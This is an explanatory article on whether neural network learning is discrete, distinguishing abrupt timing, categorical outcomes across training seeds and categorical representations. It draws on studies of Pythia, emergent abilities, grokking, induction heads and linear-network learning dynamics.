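# Three senses of discreteness in neural network learning: abrupt timing, categorical outcomes and categorical representations

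## Three claims that go under the name of discrete learning

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and by most overall measures the network improves gradually. Researchers nevertheless call learning discrete in three different senses. A skill may appear suddenly during training (abrupt timing). Networks of the same kind, trained separately, may fall into distinct groups with few cases in between (categorical outcomes). Or a trained network may encode inputs that differ only by degree as separate kinds (categorical representation).

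The distinction matters mostly to interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. In *You Know It or You Don't*, a 2025 talk at New York University, Naomi Saphra suggested that if language models naturally learn discrete concepts, understanding the models may be achievable, because people also think in discrete categories. She made the same case to a machine learning conference in *And Nothing Between*.

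### How a language model trains

A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character such as a digit. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the text. For one token, it is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1 bit when $p$ is 1/2, 10 bits when $p$ is 1/1,024, and zero when $p$ is 1.

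Training starts from random weights. At each step the training program runs the network on a batch of text, averages the loss, and works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These slopes together are the gradient. The program then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is all the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss on the batch, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of each step. In practice, training programs use refinements of this rule, but they still make many small corrections.

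*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of language models for studying this process, and much of the work on discrete learning uses them. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens. The release includes 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) per model, taken before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step.

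A run is one complete training of one network. Two runs with the same design, text and settings can still end up different, because the starting weights and the order of the data are chosen at random. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. To see how much they matter, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the originals, that gives ten seeds per size.

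A network's weights are fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change from one input to the next. All the language models discussed here are transformers, in which some activations come from attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head divides a total attention weight of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, then brings in information from them in those proportions. A head that puts nearly all its attention weight on one earlier token in effect retrieves that token's information.

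### A model that learns to copy

Suppose a language model receives the digits 7 2 9 4 1 7 2 9 4. The first five digits have begun to repeat, so a model that can copy will give a high probability to 1. The digits are in no numerical order, so counting upwards doesn't help predict it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a mechanism that does this with two attention heads in different layers. One head records at each position which token came just before it. At the second 4, the other head can then find the position whose preceding token was also a 4. That position holds the 1, so the head attends to it and raises the probability of 1 as the next token. The procedure works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

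Only some tests can show whether a model has learned this procedure or a simpler one. A small network trained only on five-digit strings followed by their repeats could learn to match tokens as above, or it could learn to output whatever stood five places back. Both rules get every new five-digit string right, so an in-distribution test, which uses fresh examples of the kind seen in training, can't distinguish them. Eight-digit strings would distinguish them by providing an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs of a kind absent from training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used such a test for arithmetic. They trained small transformers on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on additions of 40 digits.

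The three claims are easiest to distinguish using $P(t, r, x)$, the probability that run $r$ assigns to the correct next token on input $x$ after $t$ training steps.

Abrupt timing is a claim about how $P$ changes with $t$. The claim is that, for one run and one set of test strings, $P$ stays low for a long time and then climbs most of the way to 1 within a few thousand steps. A skill that improved steadily over all 143,000 steps would be a counterexample.

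Categorical outcomes is a claim about $r$. The claim is that some runs end up able to copy and others don't, so the distribution of final values of $P$ across seeds is bimodal, with peaks near 0 and 1 and a dip between them. If the final values instead formed one broad hump around 0.5, the seed would still matter a great deal, but the outcomes wouldn't be categorical.

Categorical representation is a claim about $x$, and it concerns activations more than $P$. Suppose we give one network, at one checkpoint, pairs of ten-digit strings that match in no positions, then in one, then in two, and so on up to ten. Some quantity in the activations may track repetition. If the representation is categorical, this quantity sits at one of two levels, "repeat" or "no repeat", and switches between them at some degree of match. The alternative is that it rises roughly in proportion to the number of matching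 digits.

| Claim | What varies | What stays fixed | Least data for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt timing: copying appears within a few thousand steps | Training steps | One run, one set of test strings | Scores at many checkpoints of one run |
| Categorical outcomes: some seeds end able to copy, others not | Runs, through their seeds | Model size, training text, settings, number of steps, test strings | Final scores of many runs |
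| Categorical representation: "this is a repeat" is a yes-or-no state | Inputs | One network at one checkpoint | Activations over many inputs that vary by degrees |

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a real version of the example in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They gave Pythia models a string of digits followed by the same string with its last digit missing, using all ten seeds at each of five sizes. They reported that the probability of the correct digit rose suddenly, and that some seeds of the smaller models never learned the task. These results bear on steps and runs, but not on the yes-or-no state, because the experiment did not vary how closely the second string matched the first.

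### What counts as enough data

"Many" means something different in each row of the table. For timing, the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely we can measure the length of a rise. Where Pythia's checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, a rise that took 50 steps and one that took 900 can look identical, since both fit between two neighbouring checkpoints.

The number of seeds limits what can be learned about outcomes. If one run in twenty fails to learn a skill, then ten runs will all succeed about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$), and the failing group will go unnoticed. Two runs that end far apart show that the seed matters, but they can't show a gap in the distribution, because other runs might fall between them. This is why Zhao and colleagues trained 200 seeds at each model size for their addition task. Baherwani and colleagues counted a run as successful if the correct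 digit was the model's single most likely next token at the last checkpoint. That is a sensible way to date the skill, but it sorts runs into two groups whatever the underlying probabilities are, so the count of successes alone cannot establish that outcomes are categorical.

Studies of representation most often fall short by not testing graded inputs. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked for activations in a Pythia model with a billion weights that separate passages the model had memorised from similar passages it had not. Classifiers built on those activations were right 99.9% of the time, and Slonski reports similarly high accuracy for repeated against non-repeated text. These results show that the information is present in the activations. But a thermometer also separates ice water from boiling water every time, even though temperature is continuous,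 so comparing clear cases doesn't show what happens between them.

Averages have the same weakness. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) examines texts in which a model's own output falls into a loop, and picks out the neurons whose mean activation changes most from before the loop starts to after. A neuron that switched on abruptly and one that rose gradually could show the same difference. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) gives some sign of a gradual rise. It plots activations token by token as a model slides into repetition, and in several of its examples the movement towards the "repetition" region begins during the first occurrence of the phrase, before anything has repeated. The plots cover only six trajectories, and they follow text as the model generates it instead of inputs that an experimenter has graded in advance, so they give a reason to run the test but can't stand in for it.

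The data needed to test these claims is much easier to get for some than for others. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra said that even companies that open up a model's internals rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. For most large models, then, outside researchers can test only the claim about representation. Most of the evidence on timing and outcomes comes from small models, or from large ones that researchers have partly retrained.

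### Model size is a separate axis

Scale, the size of a model or of its training, is a fourth thing one can vary, and people often confuse it with training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This defines emergence by scale and does not describe what happens during any one model's training.

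The vocabulary adds to the confusion because writers use the same words for changes along different axes. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably for a change over training steps, while other writers use these terms for a change between model sizes. "Breakthrough", meaning a sharp rise in a skill's score, is also ambiguous unless the writer names the axis.

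A plot of score against model size compares different training runs. Each model has its own weights and training history and contributes a single point, usually from its last checkpoint, so the large model isn't a later stage of the small one. Using the same seed for every run doesn't link them, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the starting weights that one seed produces at two different sizes have no meaningful relation to each other.

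Final scores can jump between model sizes even when every model learns gradually. Suppose each model takes 40,000 steps to learn to copy, and training stops at step 143,000. A small model that begins learning to copy at step 100,000 finishes by step 140,000, but a still smaller one that begins at step 140,000 has barely started when training ends. A plot of final scores against size then shows a jump between the two.

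Random variation between runs can also make performance appear to jump with model size, even when the chance of success rises smoothly. Suppose 30% of seeds learn to copy at a small size and 70% at a larger one, and a researcher trains one run at each size. The researcher will see failure followed by success 49% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.7$), no change 42% of the time, and a worse result from the larger model 9% of the time. Zhao and colleagues argue that some well-known breakthroughs with scale arise this way.

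A breakthrough along training steps can also occur without a comparable one along scale. In *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) measured how well Pythia models predict a list of nouns the second time it appears, and compared the results across training and model size. The skill appeared suddenly early in training, but it appeared at every size they tested, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and the effect was only somewhat weaker in the two smallest models.

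Even so, evidence about one axis is sometimes used to support claims about the other. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) opens with the jumps that Wei and colleagues found between model sizes, then looks for sudden changes during the training of a single small model with 3.6 million weights. Its introduction proposes that finding them would strengthen the case that emergent behaviour is intrinsic to training and not an artefact of measurement. The changes may well be real, but studying a model of one size can't show what appears only in larger models.

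Connecting the two axes requires checkpoints from several runs at each of several model sizes. The fifty Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues used meet this requirement, and the larger models learned digit copying earlier on average and in a larger share of seeds. Comparing sizes at any single step therefore mixes two effects, because some of the small models that fail at that step will learn to copy later and some never will.

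## When a skill counts as arriving suddenly in training

A skill counts as arriving suddenly when performance rises over a period that is short compared with something else, usually the whole training run. The rise always takes more than one step, because each gradient step changes the weights only slightly and the network's output probabilities vary continuously with its weights.

Take a measure $m$ of the skill, such as the mean probability of the correct digit in the copying test. Let $t_{10}$ be the step at which $m$ has made 10% of its total change over the run, and $t_{90}$ the step at which it has made 90%. In a run of $T$ steps, the width of the rise is

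$$w = \frac{t_{90} - t_{10}}{T}$$

Abrupt timing is the claim that $w$ is small. A measure that climbs in a straight line through the whole run has a width of 80%. In a Pythia run of 143,000 steps, a rise from step 21,000 to step 24,000 has a width of 2.1%. Researchers have no agreed cut-off between sudden and gradual, so reporting the width is more useful than calling a rise "sudden" or "gradual".

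A small width is not enough for a skill to count as arriving suddenly. A network that learns within its first thousand steps which words are common has a width below 1%, but the rise did not follow a long period of failure, so $t_{10}$ matters too. The width also depends on when training stopped. The 3,000-step rise would have made up 10% of the run if training had ended at step 30,000, with the skill already complete. If a noisy score crosses the 10% line several times, the researcher has to smooth the curve or say which crossing counts.

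### How the measure can create a jump

Suppose a test asks a model for ten tokens and gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it passes with probability $p^{10}$, which is about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.35 when $p$ is 0.9, and 0.90 when $p$ is 0.99. Improving $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore raises the pass probability more than the larger improvement from 0.5 to 0.9, which removes four fifths of the errors.

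Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to challenge Wei and colleagues' claim that some abilities are emergent. They argued that per-token error falls smoothly as models grow, and that researchers produce the jump by choosing a score that distorts the smooth curve. Exact match, the all-or-nothing score above, is one such score, and multiple-choice accuracy is another. If the probability of the right answer to a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1.

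They tested the idea by having four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers four or five digits long, the ability seemed to jump as models got larger when scored by exact match. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth.

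Small tests strengthen the illusion that a skill arrives suddenly. If a model's true exact-match rate is 1 in 1,024, a test of 100 strings will record no successes about 91% of the time, so a weak model will look like one with no skill. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems, every model in the family scored above chance.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the abilities that an earlier annotation had marked as emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. When they replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score sums the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They also produced jumps in small image networks by changing the metric. The networks' error in reconstructing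 pictures fell steadily as they grew, but they seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the score counted only pictures with error below a cut-off.

All of this evidence compares models of different sizes, but the arithmetic applies to any axis along which $p$ rises, including training steps. If per-token accuracy rises linearly from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last, its width is 80%. Exact match over ten tokens reaches 0.1 when per-token accuracy is 0.79, and 0.9 when it is 0.99, so its width is only 20%. Over 40 tokens, the width is 5%. Steady per-token improvement can therefore produce a steep exact-match curve, and longer answers make it steeper.

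Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. If a model copies nine out of ten strings perfectly and gets every digit of the tenth wrong, its per-token accuracy and exact-match score are both 0.9, whereas the formula gives an exact-match score of 0.35. Errors that cluster like this reduce the distortion. Researchers therefore have to plot a per-token measure for the same checkpoints to find out whether an exact-match curve is misleading, because the formula shows only that it might be.

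### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some published jumps were mirages, but said that language models might still have emergent abilities. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists tasks for which it finds their account inadequate, including modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and French-to-English translation.

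The survey also questions the formula they used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total gain by a typical gain between neighbouring model sizes. For example, if the scores at four sizes are 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median gain is 10, so the formula gives 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, even though the score rises 70 points at the last step. This weakens one of their two counts on BIG-Bench, but it doesn't affect the 92% figure, which came from the hand annotation.

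Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a more direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, tested checkpoints throughout each run on 12 benchmarks, and plotted the scores against the model's average loss on its training text. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which tested exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 in natural-logarithm units (about 3.2 bits), and then improved.

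Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two sets of examination questions with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the tipping point remained. The Brier score had already been improving somewhat before the tipping point, though they argue that such a change doesn't necessarily mean the model is getting better at the task. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the tipping point, at least on the probability measure.

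However, the scores started rising late and then climbed gradually as the loss fell past the threshold. A late start doesn't imply a short rise, since a skill can stay at chance for the first third of a run, improve steadily for the rest, and have a width above 50%. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for thresholds than for abrupt timing.

Two other studies looked directly at training steps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in its small model's training, and treats this agreement as evidence that the change was not a metric artefact. The agreement does make an artefact of any single measure less likely. But the measures include word length and vocabulary, which will change together when a model starts producing real words, so their agreement is weaker evidence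 than agreement among the same number of independent measures.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, give a cleaner example. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to read 16 numbers, then output the first number followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The loss is a continuous measure, yet it plateaued and then dropped sharply, and accuracy rose just as fast.

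In the same run, Gopalani and Hu tracked the share of attention that went to the input positions needed for each answer. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8, much more gradually than the loss fell. It grew noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. The same run was therefore abrupt by one valid continuous measure and gradual by another.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still summarises the dispute as one between sharp jumps in accuracy and an underlying loss that improves smoothly with scale. That pairing doesn't carry over to training steps, where the loss on a particular task can itself fall off a cliff. (Continuous measures can also stay in separate clusters across seeds, as Zhao and colleagues found, but that concerns outcomes and not timing.)

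The better measure depends on the question. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that a score's mathematical form isn't all that matters, because the score also has to reflect whether the model has mastered the task. An answer with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs correct sums, so for that person a jump in exact match is a real change in what the model can do. But the jump is poor evidence about how the network learned, and the probability of each token is a better guide to that.

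### Linear and logarithmic steps

Many plots of training use a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling of the step number takes up the same distance. If the axis starts at step 1, a rise has a width of $(\log t_{90} - \log t_{10}) / \log T$. This width can differ from the ordinary width by a factor of ten or more in either direction, as two hypothetical rises in a 143,000-step run show.

| Rise | Share of linear steps | Share of logarithmic steps |
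|---|---|---|
| Step 100 to step 1,000 | 0.6% | 19% |
| Step 100,000 to step 130,000 | 21% | 2.2% |

A logarithmic axis for training steps stretches early training and compresses late training, so an early rise looks more gradual on it than on a linear axis, and a late one looks more sudden. Grokking, in which a network starts to get new examples right long after it has fitted its training examples, is often plotted on a logarithmic axis. An improvement that ran from step 10,000 to step 90,000 of a 100,000-step run would take up 80% of the training but only 19% of a logarithmic axis starting at step 1.

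How sudden a rise looks on a logarithmic plot also depends on where the axis begins. The late rise in the table takes up 2.2% of an axis that begins at step 1, but 5.3% of one that begins at step 1,000.

Commenters on *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) disagreed about how abrupt phase transitions are, largely because they used different axes. The forum post discusses a mathematical theory of learning whose proponents expect training to pass through discrete phases. One commenter thought that most phase transitions happen over relatively few steps. Another replied that all known ones, counting anything with a roughly S-shaped loss curve, seem to take more than about 5% of log-steps, but put a question mark after the figure. Neither offered a survey of cases.

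Both could be right. In a run of 143,000 steps, 5% of the logarithmic axis corresponds to multiplying the step number by 1.8. A transition that starts at step 1,000 has to last about 810 steps to cover that 5%, or 0.6% of the run. One that starts at step 50,000 has to last about 40,500 steps, or 28% of the run. The claim therefore constrains late transitions much more than early ones. A skill that rose between steps 21,000 and 24,000 would refute it, since that interval covers only 1.1% of the logarithmic axis.

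For most purposes, the linear width is more useful to report first because it gives the share of data and computation used during the rise. The logarithmic width helps compare a rise with the overall loss, which tends to fall by a similar proportion each time the amount of training doubles.

### Gaps between checkpoints

Whatever the axis, a researcher working from saved checkpoints can only put bounds on the width of a rise. For example, if a skill has made 4% of its total change at step 20,000, 35% at step 21,000, 70% at step 22,000 and 95% at step 23,000, it reached the 10% point between the first two checkpoints and the 90% point between the last two. If the score never fell along the way, the rise from 10% to 90% took between 1,000 and 3,000 steps. A rise that fits between two neighbouring checkpoints has only an upper bound, here 1,000 steps. The same limit applies to the sudden rises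 in the Pythia copying experiment.

Pythia's early checkpoints, saved at doubling step numbers, are closer together in steps than later ones, but each doubling covers 5.8% of the logarithmic axis. Even if a skill goes from absent to complete between two of these checkpoints, they can't show that it took less than 5% of log-steps. Around step 50,000, neighbouring checkpoints are less than 0.2% of the axis apart, so researchers can use Pythia to test the forum claim where it is most demanding.

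Checkpoints are usually further apart for larger models. Du and colleagues saved one about every 43 billion tokens, which is 1.4% of training in their longest runs, of 3 trillion tokens. That is close enough to distinguish a rise that takes 5% of training from one that takes 50%. But 43 billion tokens is also some 20,000 Pythia steps, and an entire Pythia run would yield about seven checkpoints at that spacing. To time a rise more precisely, researchers can return to the last checkpoint before it and repeat that stretch of training with the same data, saving the weights every few steps. This requires the original data order and the internal state of the training program as well as the weights.

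### Smooth totals and sudden parts

A curve can also look more gradual than the learning behind it when it averages over several runs. If ten runs each learn a skill within 1,000 steps, but at different times spread between steps 20,000 and 80,000, their average score rises gradually over those 60,000 steps. The same can happen within one run when the measure averages over many skills learned at different times.

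Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this. They conjecture that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given quantum or not. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequencies with which text calls on them follow a power law, so that the $k$-th quantum is needed with probability

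$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how fast the frequencies fall off, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes them add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on a single quantum, and the loss on that token drops from $b$ to $a$ when the network learns the quantum. Once the network has learned the first $n$ quanta, its average loss is $a$ plus a remainder roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.

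A small example shows how smooth this is. Set $\alpha = 1$, so the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and suppose learning each quantum reduces the loss on its tokens from 1 bit to zero. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum may be inversely proportional to its frequency. If so, and the first quantum takes 100 steps, the $n$-th is learned at step $100n^2$.

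| Training steps | Quanta learned | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.058 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0.030 |
| 160,000 | 40 | 0.015 |

The average loss roughly halves whenever training time quadruples. It changes only in jumps, but the jumps soon become too small to notice. Learning the 21st quantum lowers the average loss by 0.0014 bits, less than 5% of the remaining loss.

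Michaud and colleagues showed that a real network can behave this way by training one on 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies in the training data followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss declined smoothly.

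But they had designed that data to consist of separate skills, and natural text may not be structured that way. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some individual tokens fell sharply at one size, while the loss on most tokens improved at several. They explain this by proposing that most tokens draw on many quanta. That could be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any gradual curve can be explained as a sum of jumps too small to see. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and grant that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They add that noise could explain the sharp drops, because they had only one run at each size.

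A smooth average loss curve doesn't show whether a network's skills arrived suddenly. Suppose a network has no all-or-nothing skills, and its loss on every kind of token halves each time the amount of training quadruples. Its average loss will follow practically the same curve as the one in the table, so we can't distinguish the two networks by average loss alone.

The model's predictions about training time have also been less accurate than its predictions about network size. It implies that the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ with the number of weights $N$, and as $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ with the number of training steps $S$. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the first exponent can be accurate but the second is usually too low, so real losses fall faster over training than the model implies. The paper keeps the discrete skills but changes the assumption about how long each takes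 to learn, and its alternative gives equal exponents for size and steps. The mismatch is therefore stronger evidence against the original assumption about learning times than against discrete skills.

A successful scaling law also doesn't confirm that the skills are discrete. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta model to derive a formula for training on limited text, and assumes that a model either learns a quantum or doesn't.

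Splitting the average by subtask, token or position in the answer can reveal hidden jumps. In Gopalani and Hu's number task, the network learned early to output the first number, which it only had to copy. That number is one answer in 16, or about 6% of the total gain in accuracy, so the network had mastered part of the task before the average reached its 10% mark.

Splitting a task into subtasks has its own risk: among thousands of noisy curves, some will look like steps. Schaeffer and colleagues make this point about BIG-Bench, which has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families to combine. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing the subtasks before looking at their curves, or by checking the steepest curves on fresh test examples.

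A report that a skill arrived suddenly in training should therefore state:

- the measure, its starting and final values, the size of the test, and whether a continuous measure of the same outputs shows the same rise;
- the steps at which the measure passed 10% and 90% of its total change, and the length of the run;
- whether the plot uses linear or logarithmic steps, and where a logarithmic axis begins;
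- the spacing of the checkpoints around the rise, with the shortest and longest widths it allows;
- what the curve averages over, whether tokens, tasks or runs, and how the researchers chose the cases they show.

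## What changes inside a network when a skill arrives suddenly

Small, steady corrections to the weights can produce a long period of little improvement and then a fast rise in performance, even in a network simple enough to solve on paper. That network provides a baseline for the measured cases because it shows how abrupt learning can be with ordinary gradient descent alone.

### The simplest network with a sudden rise

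Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. Such a network with two layers of weights can compute only what a one-layer network can, but the timing of its learning is very different.

Suppose the network has to learn one association, so that an input of 1 produces an output of $s$. One weight, $u$, connects the input to a hidden unit, and another, $v$, connects the hidden unit to the output. The output is then $a = uv$, which is the strength of the association so far. Gradient descent on the squared error, in very small steps, gives

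$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = v(s - uv), \qquad \tau \frac{dv}{dt} = u(s - uv)$$

where $\tau$ is a unit of time that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. Each weight's correction is proportional to the other weight, so while both are tiny, neither moves much. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the strength follows

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

From a starting strength $a_0$, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

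$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

While $a$ is far below $s$, it grows by a constant factor per unit of time. With $s = 1$, it grows tenfold every $1.15\tau$. After a ten-thousandfold increase from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, the output is still at only 1% of its target. The growth becomes visible only in the last two tenfold steps, and then slows as $a$ approaches $s$.

The strength reaches half of $s$ at time $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/a_0 - 1)$, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes $\frac{\tau}{s}\ln 9$. The starting strength $a_0$ affects only the first of these times. The table gives both times for $s = 1$, with networks of one and three layers for comparison. The one-layer network follows $\tau\,da/dt = s - a$, and the three-layer network, with equal weights across layers, follows $\tau\,da/dt = 3a^{4/3}(s - a)$.

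| Layers of weights | Starting strength | Time to half strength | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ | $0.7\tau$ | $2.2\tau$ |
| 2 | $10^{-6}$ | $6.9\tau$ | $2.2\tau$ |
| 2 | $10^{-12}$ | $13.8\tau$ | $2.2\tau$ |
| 3 | $10^{-6}$ | $99\tau$ | $2.0\tau$ |

The second layer adds a wait without making the rise any faster. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli later point out in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) that the transition can become arbitrarily sharp, relative to the wait, as the starting weights shrink. With two layers, it sharpens very slowly as the weights shrink. For the rise to take only 2% as long as the wait, $a_0$ would have to be around $10^{-95}$, whereas with three layers $10^{-6}$ is small enough.

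Real data contain many associations, and the 2018 paper shows how to split them into independent ones, each with its own $s$. The network learns stronger associations earlier and faster. Given facts about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, it separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Its prediction that a salmon can fly therefore rises at first, because it has learned that the salmon is an animal but not yet which kind, and falls once it separates birds from fish.

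This analysis assumes small starting weights and associations that don't interfere with one another. The 2013 paper also reports that a network with a nonlinear hidden layer produced curves close to the calculated ones, but adds that the match probably depends on the task. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that the stages still occur with the noise of training on random batches, though each takes longer.

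The strength $a$ is a real number that passes through every value between its start and $s$, and any small positive start leads to the same $s$. The network therefore learns suddenly without having an all-or-nothing internal state or more than one final outcome. (Stopping every run at the same step could still separate the runs that have risen from those that haven't.)

### Induction heads and grokking

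An early example of a sudden change with a known mechanism in language models is the formation of induction heads, which, as in the digit example, find an earlier match and copy what followed it. Olsson and colleagues found that transformers with more than one layer go through a short period early in training when these heads form and most in-context learning appears. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on tokens late in a text, where there is more to copy from, than on tokens near its start. The change is visible as a bump in the training loss.

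The heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer's design to move the bump to a different point in training. The heads and in-context learning moved with it, which is good evidence that the two are connected. But because they arrive in the same period, the experiment doesn't show whether the heads had been growing unnoticed beforehand.

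Grokking gives much clearer evidence of hidden growth. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

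They then worked out how the finished network did it. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For inputs $x$ and $y$, it scores each candidate answer $z$ by summing terms of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(x + y - z)\right)$$

over five values of $k$. Every term equals 1 when $z$ is the right answer. For a wrong answer the terms partly cancel, so the right answer gets the highest total. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network to chance, whereas removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

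Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They calculated one loss after removing everything except the five frequencies, and another after removing only those five. Both losses changed continuously before test accuracy jumped. The researchers describe three phases: the network memorises the training pairs, gradually builds the general method, and then loses the memorised answers.

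Test accuracy jumps in the last phase, when the general method is already in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that memorised material adds noise to the network's output on new pairs, which obscures the general method's contribution until enough of the noise is gone. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removes this noise. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without regularisation (weight decay or something similar) did not grok.

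This is the best evidence that a sudden jump in score can hide gradual growth. But Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, so they can use the measures to explain a jump afterwards but can't easily use them to predict one. Grokking also depends on a network memorising a fixed set of examples. A network that sees new examples at every step has little to memorise, so a sudden drop in its training loss needs a different explanation.

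### Internal changes that are themselves sudden

In other cases, an internal structure appears abruptly before the skill does. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Some attention heads in a trained BERT specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one might attend from a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues measured this structure by how well the attention recovers the grammatical links in a sentence. They measured grammatical skill by checking whether the model assigned a higher probability to an acceptable sentence than to an unacceptable one paired with it.

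The loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of the fall, the attention structure rose sharply and then levelled off. Grammatical skill then rose sharply as the loss kept falling. All three plotted runs showed this order.

Chen and colleagues dated each change by the training step at which the curve's slope increased most. Any curve has such a step, even one that rises slowly, so the dates alone don't show that the changes were sudden. But the jumps remained when they used continuous measures and when they plotted the curves against the size of the weights instead of the step number.

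To test whether the structure was needed, they added a penalty to the loss for attention between grammatically linked words. Models trained with the penalty throughout did not develop the more complex grammatical skills. When they rewarded this attention instead, grammatical skill began to jump before the structure had levelled off, which suggests that the skill needs only a certain amount of the structure. But the structure also competes with other useful ways of predicting words, so penalising it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model for a long time, though the advantage faded with more training.

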